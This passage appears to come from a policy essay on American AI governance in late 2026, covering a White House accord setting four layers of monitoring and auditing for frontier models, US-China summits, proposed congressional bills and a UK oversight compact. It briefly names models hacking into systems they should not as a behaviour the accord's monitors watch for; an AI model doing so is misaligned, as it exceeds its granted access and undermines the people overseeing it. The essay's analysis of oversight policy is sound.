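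Later on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that build frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't.
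2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, with no stated penalty for breaking the agreement. Amodei nevertheless welcomed both the accord and the incident channel. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become, so a company could follow the accord and still race to superintelligence.

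Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Trump said that America opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Yet Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, but not what the term meant. Given how Trump uses the word, they may have been discussing AI in general.

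Bessent also argued that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument for having the best frontier models doesn't depend on superintelligence and would apply even if progress stopped next year.

At the end of November, Amodei published an outline of a law to slow frontier development. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. But it is about the plan's motives and side effects and doesn't settle whether AI that builds its own successors is dangerous.

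On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Much of this resembles what American companies had already promised in the accord. The Trump administration objects mainly to an international body or treaty enforcing such commitments. Kratsios had said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A voluntary compact is therefore more likely to win American support than a binding one, though it would do less to restrain a race.

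Congress became more active in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would go furthest, by requiring approval before any release. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Democrats were taking up the issue after the scandal over Nvidia.

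These bills pass the test, since models that can help with hacking or biological weapons are dangerous enough even if they aren't superintelligent. The bills could also give America a legal way to hold back from building superintelligence, but only if the regulator could act on models that a company had trained but didn't plan to release, because those are the ones that would build their successors.

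The White House has become stricter about its voluntary accord. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Neither a race nor a settled alternative

The evidence that America has chosen a race comes mostly from what its leaders say. Trump talks about winning AI as if it could be won once, refuses to slow down and rejects international rules. A government in a race would also want the November chip rule and the support for giant data centres.

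But a government that believed in the race would probably have acted differently by now. The signs that Chan suggested for spotting a Chinese race can also be applied to the United States. Washington hasn't taken control of the companies' compute, merged the labs into one project, or adopted the crash programme that the U.S.-China commission recommended in 2024. It let Nvidia sell H200s to China, left a gap in its controls on foreign data centres for well over a year, and encourages companies to publish open models. The gap in the controls might be incompetence, but the other choices were deliberate.

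The goal of a general technology lead explains American policy much better than a race to superintelligence does. The government wants Americans to use AI more, foreigners to buy it, and factories and power stations to support it. The slogan about winning can also be read this way, since politicians say they want to win in cars and steel too. The exceptions, such as policies on skilled immigration and chip sales, are mostly cases where the administration has pursued a general lead badly or can't decide how to pursue it.

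The United States has chosen to pursue a general technology lead, though not consistently, and hasn't decided what to do about superintelligence. That leaves the decision to companies, some of which are trying to build it. A government can end up in a race this way without choosing one, because each lab that speeds up gives the others, and eventually China, a reason to do the same.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the US government can stop a company when it wants to, but it isn't clear what would make it do so again. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were keeping details of the AI testing framework secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any level of capability would lead the government to intervene.
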